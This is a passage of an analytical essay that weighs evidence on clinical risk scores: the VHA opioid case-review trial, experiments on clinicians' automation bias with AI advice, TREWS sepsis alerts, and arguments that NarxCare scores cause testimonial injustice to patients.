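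Strombotne, Legler and colleagues report the results in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (2022). They studied the 44,042 patients whose risk lay between the two cutoffs and left out those above 16.56%, who were "very high" risk throughout. An odds ratio below 1 in the last column means the outcome was less likely under the lower cutoff.

| | Higher cutoff (no mandatory review) | Lower cutoff (mandatory review) | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
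|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 | |
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | odds ratio 5.1 (3.6–7.2) |
| Safeguards per patient | 2.65 | 2.99 | 0.50 more (0.39–0.61) |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% | odds ratio 0.78 (0.65–0.94) |
| Recorded opioid overdose | 1.0% | 1.0% | odds ratio 1.18 (0.81–1.73) |
| Recorded suicide-related event | 0.7% | 1.0% | odds ratio 0.59 (0.33–1.05) |
| Any of nine recorded adverse events | 12.2% | 12.2% | odds ratio 1.00 (0.88–1.13) |

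Clinicians could already see the patients' risk percentages, but the duty made reviews seven times as common among patients with the same predicted risk. Even so, seven in ten patients who were supposed to have a review had none on record. The longer list strained the centres, and some had to simplify their procedures to get through it.

The figures for "any adverse event" are less reliable than they look. The paper gives 12.2% in its text and 11.5% in a table, and the counts listed with the 11.5% exceed the combined counts for the nine separate events, which is impossible if each patient is counted once. The separate events don't show a clear change either, so the error probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

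#### Did the mandate save lives?

The adjusted odds of dying within 127 days were 22% lower under the lower cutoff, although the crude death rate was slightly higher. Adjustment is normal in a stepped-wedge trial, because patients under the new policy enter later and death rates can change in the meantime. The groups also differed in ways that could hide a benefit. The researchers stopped following patients under the old policy when their centre switched, so for some there was less time in which a death could be counted. The old-policy group also included everyone already at high risk when the trial began, while later patients had often only just become high risk and may have been sicker.

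The result still depends heavily on the adjustment. An odds ratio of 0.78 implies that about 8.7% of the patients under the lower cutoff would have died without the mandate, compared with the 6.9% who did, a difference of 1.8 deaths per 100 patients. But the mandate led to only about 26 more reviews per 100 patients, and at a death rate of 8.7%, 2.2 of those 26 patients would have been expected to die. If the benefit came entirely from the reviews, they prevented about four in five of those deaths within four months, which few medical treatments do.

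The number would be more plausible if teams reviewed the sickest patients first, or if the new label prompted doctors to act without a recorded review. The true effect may also be smaller. At the weak end of the confidence interval, the reviews would have had to prevent about a quarter of the deaths, which is still a large share but much more plausible.

Overdoses and suicides can't easily account for the whole reduction in deaths. The patients' average predicted risk was about 8% a year, or roughly 2.8% over the 127 days, and most of those events would not have been fatal. Preventing 1.8 deaths per 100 patients would have meant stopping nearly two thirds of the expected events, but recorded events did not fall. Much of the benefit, if it is real, must have come from preventing other deaths. Better coordinated care could have done this, since about half of these patients had at least six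 other illnesses.

Mortality was also an exploratory outcome, added after the trial had started. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), the trial's public registration, lists adverse events as the primary outcome, and reviews and safeguards as secondary ones. Strombotne and colleagues had a sensible reason for adding deaths, because the VHA's records include every death but not overdoses treated at other hospitals. A review may also bring patients back to VHA doctors, who record more of their overdoses and falls, and that could hide a real reduction. But each extra outcome gives researchers another chance of finding a difference by luck, and mortality was the only patient outcome that clearly improved after adjustment.

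#### What the trial cannot separate

The trial tested the label and the duty together. It did not test whether showing clinicians a score helps, because STORM's percentage appeared on the dashboard both before and after the change. The label alone might have been enough to draw attention to these patients, or the duty might have worked just as well with a plain list of names. To separate the two effects, the VHA would have needed some centres with only the label and others with only the duty.

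The trial also did not test whether the model picked the right patients. A meeting of specialists in pain, addiction and mental health might help almost anyone who takes opioids and has several illnesses. To show that the score added something, the trial would have had to compare these patients with others chosen another way, such as by dose or at random.

A review team could recommend naloxone, a suicide safety plan, addiction treatment, a drug test or an earlier appointment, and the researchers counted these together. They suggest that changes in opioid prescribing may also have contributed, but they did not report how many patients lost their opioids or whether anyone's pain got worse.

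#### Patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder

A second analysis of the trial found that case review was associated with higher mortality among patients with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Auty, Barr and colleagues published it in *Addiction* in 2023, and the physician Darius Rastegar summarises it in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*. Of the 28,251 patients, 19,321 were in the control group and 8,930 in the group assigned to case review. Overall, 1.4% died within 90 days. The adjusted odds of death were 1.7 times as high in the case review group, which would be roughly eight extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

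Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards, the odds of death were 5.9 times as high as in the control group. Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, or that centres had too little to offer people with a new diagnosis. Other evidence makes the first explanation plausible. In 2020 Elizabeth Oliva, one of STORM's developers, and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that veterans were more likely to die by overdose or suicide after stopping opioids, particularly if they had taken them for a long time.

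The 5.9 is nevertheless weak evidence. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it isn't randomised because it depends on what happened after the diagnosis. A patient who died within days of the diagnosis couldn't fill another prescription, and so could be counted as having "stopped". The mandate may also have changed which patients stopped. AHRQ's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023) overstates the finding by describing these patients as having had their opioids discontinued after case review. The comparison used prescriptions before and after diagnosis, and in the main trial most patients assigned to a review never had one.

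The two mortality results are compatible because they come from very different groups of patients. Even allowing for the shorter follow-up, patients in the second analysis died at about a third of the rate in the main trial. A review could help a man with heart failure, diabetes and four prescribers who rarely talk, and harm a woman whose doctor treats a new addiction diagnosis as a reason to stop her opioids. Both effects depend on statistical adjustment, so it is possible that neither is real. Checking the harm is more urgent, because the VHA could reduce it without ending the reviews by making sure that patients who are taken off opioids get addiction treatment and close follow-up.

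#### A threat that did not work

The VHA also tested whether pressure would make centres complete more reviews. It sent each centre one of two versions of its order, again chosen at random. One warned that any centre that had completed fewer than 97% of its reviews after six months would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and extra oversight. The other set the same target without the warning.

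The warning seems to have made no difference or to have backfired. *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) compared 89 centres early in the programme, when only the top 1% of patients needed a review. Centres that received the warning completed 71% of their reviews, compared with 78% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the warned centres, 11% met the target, compared with 30% of the rest. The 97% target was hard to meet, because a typical centre had 18 patients on its list and would have fallen short by leaving out one.

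*Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) examined all 140 centres. Patients were significantly more likely to have a review at centres where there had been no warning, and the warning had no detectable effect on adverse events or deaths.

Rogal and colleagues offer several explanations. Six months may have been too short, or the two orders too similar. Some regional managers imposed their own oversight on every centre, which would have reduced the difference between centres. Staff may also have resented the threat. The threat was mild, targeted an institution and consisted partly of help, so the result doesn't show that an individual doctor would ignore the risk of losing a licence.

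Centres where more staff had received one-to-one training on pain and opioid safety before the order completed more of their reviews, and so did centres that monitored their progress and met regularly to share lessons. These are associations, and better-run hospitals may do more of everything. Five of the 68 methods in the survey involved patients, and only 13% of centres reported using any of them.

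## Whether clinicians overrule scores they have reason to doubt

Clinicians who are free to overrule a score still have to notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this by planting errors in a computer's output and counting how many people follow them. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine despite good evidence against it.

### Experiments with planted errors

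One such trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. Reviewers who didn't know which advice a doctor had received scored the doctors' reasoning. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, and the gap after adjustment was 14 points.

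If the gap came entirely from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in those cases. It might have been larger if every participant had read ChatGPT's advice, since only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines two effects. Wrong advice misled some doctors, and they did not get the correct advice that helped the others. A doctor who ignored every recommendation could have scored below the first group without any automation bias.

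An October 2026 experiment used something closer to a risk score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a sentence interpreting it. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%).

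Earlier research had found that wrong suggestions could mislead even experts. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The senior residents in the 2026 experiment may have done better because they read written reports, and a wildly wrong percentage would contradict the description of the lesion. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves.

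Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how biased models affected 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosing the cause of patients' respiratory failure. One model was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. Because this study included unaided judgments, it shows more clearly than the Pakistani trial that bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are with no advice.

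Newer trials have tested remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the traffic light could miss an error that all of them share. A hospital with a single sepsis score has no comparable models to check it against.

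Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial at working clinics, where the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the researchers did not plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

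### Why an override rate is not enough

A clinician can err by following a score when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Discouraging one mistake can easily encourage the other. A doctor who ignores every alert avoids automation bias but will miss the patients whom the alerts correctly identify.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer and citations from a language model called CORA and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the 219 responses in which only the doctor's first answer or only CORA's answer was right.

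| | Followed CORA | Overruled CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | 110 | 61 |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | 17 | 31 |

The doctors overruled CORA in 92 of the 219 responses, or 42%, but CORA had been right in two thirds of those cases. If they had overruled all 48 of CORA's wrong answers and only 44 of its right ones, their override rate would have been the same, but they would have been right 175 times instead of 141. They would also have done better by always following CORA, which was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements.

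The override rate also depends on how often the advice is wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen recommending drug doses for sepsis. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's headline figure of 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.) A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors stopped 47% of all recommendations. If only one in 20 had been unsafe, doctors stopping recommendations at the same rates would have stopped about 32%, and nearly nine in ten of those would have been safe.

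Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because "safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and a doctor could still prefer another. The unsafe doses were so extreme that they were easier to spot than many real errors.

Hospital figures are even harder to interpret. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of drug safety alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. That low rate could reflect good judgment, because only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis in the 2021 evaluation of Epic's original model, so staff who recognised every false alarm would have dismissed about 88%. To tell good judgment from alert fatigue, the hospital would have to check whether staff acknowledged the alerts for patients who had sepsis.

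A clinician's agreement with a score does not show that she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. A nurse who treats a flagged patient may have followed the score or reached the same conclusion on her own.

### British GPs and a cancer score

In Britain, general practitioners (GPs) can refer a patient with suspected cancer for an urgent specialist appointment. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) asked 157 GPs to assess 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. For each case, the GPs estimated the patient's risk and said how likely they were to refer. They were then shown the estimate from QCancer, an established British risk score, without being told its name, and could revise both answers.

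The share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%. A decision counted as appropriate if the GP was likely to refer a patient whose QCancer risk was 3% or more, the threshold set by NICE, England's guideline body, or unlikely to refer a patient whose risk was lower. Any GP who changed a decision to match the algorithm therefore counted as having improved. This standard is defensible, because QCancer has performed well on large numbers of real patients. But the patients in the study were hypothetical, so it could not show that GPs would find more cancers. The researchers also built the cases from the facts that QCancer uses, so GPs had little chance to notice something the score had left out, which is the best reason to overrule a score.

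Much of the improvement came from uncertain GPs reaching a decision. In the 63% and 68% figures, "uncertain" is treated as inappropriate. When responses in which a GP was uncertain before or after seeing the score are excluded, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 75.2% to 77.5%. GPs reversed a decision in only 95 of 3,140 responses. The published counts imply that 77 of these reversals moved towards the 3% rule and 18 away from it. The researchers hadn't told the GPs about the threshold, and a GP who had guessed a risk of 20% and then saw a score of 5% might reasonably have thought that a referral was no longer necessary.

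GPs were much more willing to accept a warning than reassurance. They had overestimated the risk in 70% of responses, but their odds of changing their inclination to refer were about three times as high when they had underestimated it. One wrote that a low estimate "doesn't really influence if I change my answers but a high likelihood does."

A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary appointment, and a threshold as low as 3% already allows for this. A GP who refers patients well below 3% for the same reason is counting the harm of a missed cancer twice.

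Half of the GPs also read how QCancer's developers had built and tested it. Nine in ten of them said they would trust it, and they felt more positive about it at the end, but the information had no detectable effect on their decisions.

### What changes clinicians' responses

#### Judging first

The GPs had to give their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that this anchored them and that they might otherwise have relied on the algorithm more. Judging first could therefore protect clinicians from wrong scores, but it could also reduce how much they benefit from correct ones.

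The evidence is mixed on whether it matters when clinicians see a model's advice. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians used a language model built for collaboration either before or after forming their own opinion. The two groups scored 9.9 and 6.8 points higher, respectively, than clinicians with conventional resources, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The trial measured overall diagnostic performance, so it doesn't show which order helps clinicians reject bad advice.

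Judging first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the score. Without that record, a hospital cannot tell which clinicians changed their minds after seeing it. But many scores appear beside a patient's name before the doctor has met the patient, as NarxCare's often do.

#### Showing a risk or giving an instruction

Clinicians have more room to use their own judgment when an algorithm gives only a percentage than when it tells them what to do. Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested this difference in 2022 with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who read about callers in mental health crises and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without advice from an algorithm, participants showed no racial or religious bias. They called the police more often for Black and Muslim men when a biased algorithm told them what to do, but their decisions stayed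 unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence.

A newer trial suggests that a direct instruction can sometimes work better than a set of options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care doctors to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for difficult sepsis cases. The doctors saw one recommended treatment, several options to consider, or several to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

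| | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats was significantly better or worse than no AI, but showing a single recommendation was significantly better than showing options to avoid. When a recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as accepting the fluids but changing the drugs. An audit that only recorded whether they "followed" or "overruled" the advice would miss this. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the patient, while a list led them to spend their effort working out what the software meant.

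Lists of treatments to avoid could also do harm. When the software's list included good treatments, doctors chose one of them in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI. A high risk score could have a similar effect if a doctor reads it as a warning against prescribing.

#### Adding an explanation

Explanations often make people more willing to follow advice without helping them find its errors. In Jabbour's study, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model recovered only 2.3 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. In the simulated ward, doctors noticed unsafe recommendations and looked at them more than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations or return to the patient's chart.

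Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors.

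Their own figures give only limited support for that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the basic output. The reasoning looks better when compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, because radiologists given the list followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the basic output. When its advice was equally good or bad in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

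Citations can mislead in a similar way. When doctors were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 responses where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations did not necessarily change their minds.

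Even signs of agreement within a system can be persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used car prices with help from a system that assessed both photographs and specifications. People followed the system's advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although the advice was 75% accurate whether or not they did. A clinician could make the same mistake with NarxCare, whose scores often rise together because they come from the same prescriptions.

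#### Making disagreement easy or hard

Small obstacles can make people think before accepting advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to improve meals with help from a simulated AI. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. They also liked these designs less, which matters if a hospital wants its staff to use a system.

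Many hospital systems make it harder to disagree with an alert than to follow it. At UC Davis, a nurse needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. Other systems make clinicians dismiss the same alert repeatedly. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) quotes a doctor who called an older sepsis alert "irritating" because it kept telling staff to reorder a lactate test, even after they had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. A clinician can stop such an alert by ordering the test, but the record then suggests that they agreed with it.

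### TREWS and the confirm-or-dismiss step

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, replaced this alert. It estimates sepsis risk from a patient's history, symptoms and test results. When it raises an alert, a clinician opens the TREWS page in the health record and enters an evaluation that either confirms sepsis or dismisses the alert.

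Over two years at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, DC, the sepsis warning system TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. So they were willing to respond to alerts and to disagree with them. Unlike ignored alerts, explicit evaluations also give a hospital cases to review.

A confirmation does not prove that the alert was right, however. The published figures imply about 10,700 confirmed alerts, but only about 8,000 of the patients whom TREWS flagged met a retrospective definition of sepsis, so at least a quarter of the confirmed alerts were for patients who didn't meet it. Some clinicians may have followed false alarms, or they may have correctly recognised sepsis that the definition missed.

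At the hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians, TREWS issued an alert only after a sign of organ trouble appeared. Staff had asked for this so that they could check the alert at the bedside. Clinicians can more easily overrule an alert for a good reason when they can check it, but the delay loses some of the early warning that such systems are meant to provide.

Clinicians interviewed about an AI sepsis alert system said that they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it, though people may not notice when advice has swayed them. None of them fully understood the model, and they didn't think that understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They trusted it because of experience, colleagues' recommendations and evidence that it worked. These interviews cast doubt on the view of an adviser to the American Medical Association,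 quoted in Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, who credits the system's success to showing users what had triggered each alert.

#### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered nearly two hours sooner than the others and were less likely to die. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives the adjusted difference in mortality as 3.3 percentage points, and Medical Xpress (2022) reports 4.5 points for patients the system had also marked as high risk. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health.

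These results do not show that the alerts caused the benefit, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The slower group consisted of patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed, confirmed late or never addressed. A doctor who confirms sepsis already suspects it and will usually order antibiotics, while one who dismisses the alert usually won't. The same gap in treatment times would appear if TREWS had only recorded doctors' opinions without influencing them.

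The difference in deaths could arise in the same way. Suppose that 100 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 100 have sepsis that is hard to recognise, of whom 20% die. Doctors quickly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 20 of the others. Even if the alert has no effect on anyone, the death rates will be

confirmed quickly: (80 × 10% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 12%

not confirmed quickly: (20 × 10% + 80 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 18%.

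The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which should remove some of this difference. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, which may not show that a patient's case was confusing or that the ward was short of staff. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of a real benefit if doctors confirmed the sickest patients first.

A cluster-randomised trial would avoid both biases. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in Thailand that compared a machine learning alert with standard care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, against about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but the trial tested a different system from TREWS.

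### Rank, experience and lost skill

Senior clinicians reject AI diagnoses more often than junior ones, but they are not always right to. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a 2026 study in which doctors diagnosed images of the ear, first alone and then with AI. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. Professors who rejected it reached the right diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents.

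Junior doctors can compensate by asking for help. In the simulated ward, they asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for doctors with at least five years of intensive care experience. The two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of unsafe recommendations, 94% and 91%. A rule that lets junior staff overrule a score is therefore more useful if a senior colleague is available to discuss the score with them.

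Clinicians could also become less able to disagree with a score if they stop practising without AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Patients and workloads may have changed over the same period, and the study didn't test whether the doctors became worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. Doctors interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* also raised loss of skill as a risk, but whether risk scores cause it remains largely a matter of prediction.

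A score can also improve clinicians' judgment if they make their own estimate first and then compare the two. In the cancer study, the average gap between the GPs' initial estimates and QCancer's shrank from 17.3 points in the first session to 15.7 in the second, at least a day later. This small change is an improvement only if QCancer is right. Clinicians who practised the same way with a biased score could pick up its bias, and would then have less reason to doubt the score.

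## What a risk score does to a patient's word

A doctor who doubts a risk score can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, but a patient who doubts it often has only their own account to offer. A high score can make the doctor less willing to believe that account.

### Kathryn's case

In July 2020 a woman went to an American hospital with severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The journalist Maia Szalavitz, who told her story in *Wired* the following year, called her Kathryn. Opioids had mostly controlled Kathryn's pain in the past, and the hospital gave her some. A couple of days later it sent her home, still unwell. As she was leaving, someone told her she didn't seem to be aware of "how high some risk scores are in your chart".

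Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, recounts the case of Kathryn, whose gynaecologist stopped treating her because of her high NarxCare scores. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. Nobody had told her that NarxCare played any part in her care. She eventually worked out that her scores were high because strong drugs prescribed for her sick pets had been counted as hers. If NarxCare counts vets like other prescribers, a few of them could have raised her scores considerably. She could find no way to clear her record, and doctors continued to turn her away.

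Kathryn was asking people to believe that she was in pain, that she had never misused drugs, and that some of the drugs on her record were for animals. Her score was at most evidence about misuse. NarxCare has no data on pain, and a phone call to the vet could have settled who the drugs were for.

### The score as a marker of trustworthiness

Testimonial injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), means giving a person's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice. A doctor commits it if he discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that automated PDMP scores lead to the same wrong. The argument of Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, has four steps:

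1. When doctors can't verify what a patient tells them, they rely on other signs of whether to believe the patient.
2. Doctors treat a high PDMP score as a sign that a patient is untrustworthy.
3. A high score is not a good reason to distrust someone.
4. Patients with high scores therefore get less credit than they deserve, and suffer a testimonial injustice.

Fricker calls the signs that a speaker can be believed "markers of trustworthiness". In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one, so people doubted women's word for a reason that had nothing to do with honesty. A doctor hardly needs such a marker when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but chronic pain often doesn't show up on any test, and the decision to prescribe then depends heavily on whether the doctor believes the patient.

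Pozzi accepts that doctors may disbelieve a patient for a good reason, so her argument depends on whether a high score is a good reason. She objects that scores rest on correlations across a population, which may not hold for a particular patient, and that Bamboo Health reveals too little for anyone to check the result. She also relies on Oliva's claim that the inputs include criminal history and past trauma. The company denies this.

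Error rates would support her better. Of the patients whom Epic's opioid score flagged, 6.9% had an overdose or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder within a year. Suppose that they were the only flagged patients already misusing opioids, and that every flagged patient denied it. A doctor who disbelieved all the denials would be wrong about 93 patients in every 100. Doctors don't record all the misuse they recognise, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be more than seven times as high before most of the denials were false. A flag like this can justify further questions, but not the conclusion that a patient is lying.

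Pozzi also argues that scores turn an individual failing into a structural one. She quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who writes that institutions can be "set up to exclude people without anyone having to decide to do so". A colleague may notice one doctor's prejudice and correct it, but every doctor who opens the record sees the same score. Pozzi calls the result a "contestability vacuum", because patients have nowhere to get an inaccurate score corrected.

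### What doctors said about the database

To show that doctors use scores this way, Pozzi cites clinician interviews that Hildebran, Leichtling and colleagues published between 2014 and 2017. One clinician described "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the PDMP secret from patients as much as possible. Another left the room to look up the report, then confronted anyone who seemed to be lying: "It seems like you haven't been very honest with me." Clinicians also reported that when a new patient's PDMP profile was worrying, they declined to prescribe unless the condition was acute and verifiable. That exception fits Pozzi's view that credibility matters most when a doctor cannot check what the patient says.

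But these clinicians were talking about PDMP reports, not scores. The reports list prescriptions, and a list can contradict what a patient says. If she denies having had any opioids this month and the report shows two prescriptions, the doctor has a fair reason to doubt her. A Narx Score of 632 doesn't contradict any particular statement, so the confrontation Pozzi quotes is weak evidence about scores. Scores could still do more damage than lists, because a three-digit number has no entries that a patient can explain, as Kathryn could explain a vet's name on a list.

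The interviews therefore support the claim that prescription data affect which patients doctors believe, but they do not show whether adding a score makes this better or worse. NarxCare displays the prescription list and the score together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to show some clinicians the list alone and others the list with the score, then ask how much they believed the same patient. Pozzi cites no study of this kind.

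The evidence about secrecy applies more easily to scores, because a patient who doesn't know what the doctor has read can't correct it, whether it was a list or a score. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (2024) extends the point to institutions, arguing that their opacity can lead to new testimonial injustices.

A doctor can also believe a patient and still refuse to prescribe. Kathryn's gynaecologist may have believed her completely but thought that a patient with such a score put a doctor's licence at risk. In that case, Kathryn would have been just as badly off, but a more trusting doctor would not have solved her problem.

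### Automation bias or prejudice

A commentary by Nguyen on the testimonial paper argues that the harm is mainly automation bias, and that teaching doctors the limits of the software could reduce it. Pozzi had already given automation bias as a reason not to judge patients by their scores. In her reply, reprinted in Pozzi (2024), *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, she answers that even a sceptical doctor would find it hard to go against a high score. She overstates the law when she says it requires doctors to observe PDMP recommendations, since most state laws require them only to check the prescription history. Her answer would be stronger if it relied on doctors' fear of investigators and licensing boards, which training in statistics would not remove.

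*Privilege Under Review* (Hummel, 2026) uses automation bias to raise a more serious objection. In Fricker's theory, a prejudice is a judgment that resists counterevidence because the person is emotionally invested in it, and the prejudices that matter most are about social groups. A doctor who trusts software too much may have no such prejudice against women, Black patients or people in pain. If so, the patient has suffered an error, possibly a terrible one, but not a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

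Pozzi could reply that a high score puts the patient into a group many doctors already distrust, people who seek drugs. The score would then lead the doctor to apply an existing prejudice to this patient. How the doctor responds to an explanation could show which account is right. If she phones the vet, learns about the pets and changes her mind, she had only trusted the score too much. If she hears the same explanation and still thinks Kathryn is lying, prejudice is the more likely cause.

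### Whose judgment is more accurate

Hummel also argues that nobody can call a loss of credibility unjust without comparing the score's accuracy with that of the people it overrides. If a score predicts addiction better than doctors and patients do, giving it more weight than a patient's assurance may be a proper response to the evidence. In an example he borrows from Morten Byskov, airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but most know nothing about flying a plane, so ignoring their advice does them no injustice.

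Meehl's broken leg example fits some of what patients say better than the rest. Many people are probably poor judges of their own risk of future addiction. But Kathryn was reporting a fact when she said that her pets had taken the drugs, and she was the expert on that subject. A score could be excellent on average and still be wrong about her, because it had no input for what she knew. Like the broken leg, this fact was easy to check and would have changed the prediction.

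Hummel thinks NarxCare fails his test anyway, and that its use does cause epistemic injustice. He cites Cochran's study, in which false flags were more common among people in worse pain. That evidence doesn't meet his own standard. Cochran's team didn't compare the score with the judgment of unaided doctors. They also checked the score against patients' own answers to a questionnaire, so they assumed the patients were telling the truth. The study therefore can't show that a patient's word is more reliable than the score. A fair test would record what doctors and patients expected before anyone saw the score, then compare both sets of expectations and the score with something independent, such as later diagnoses.

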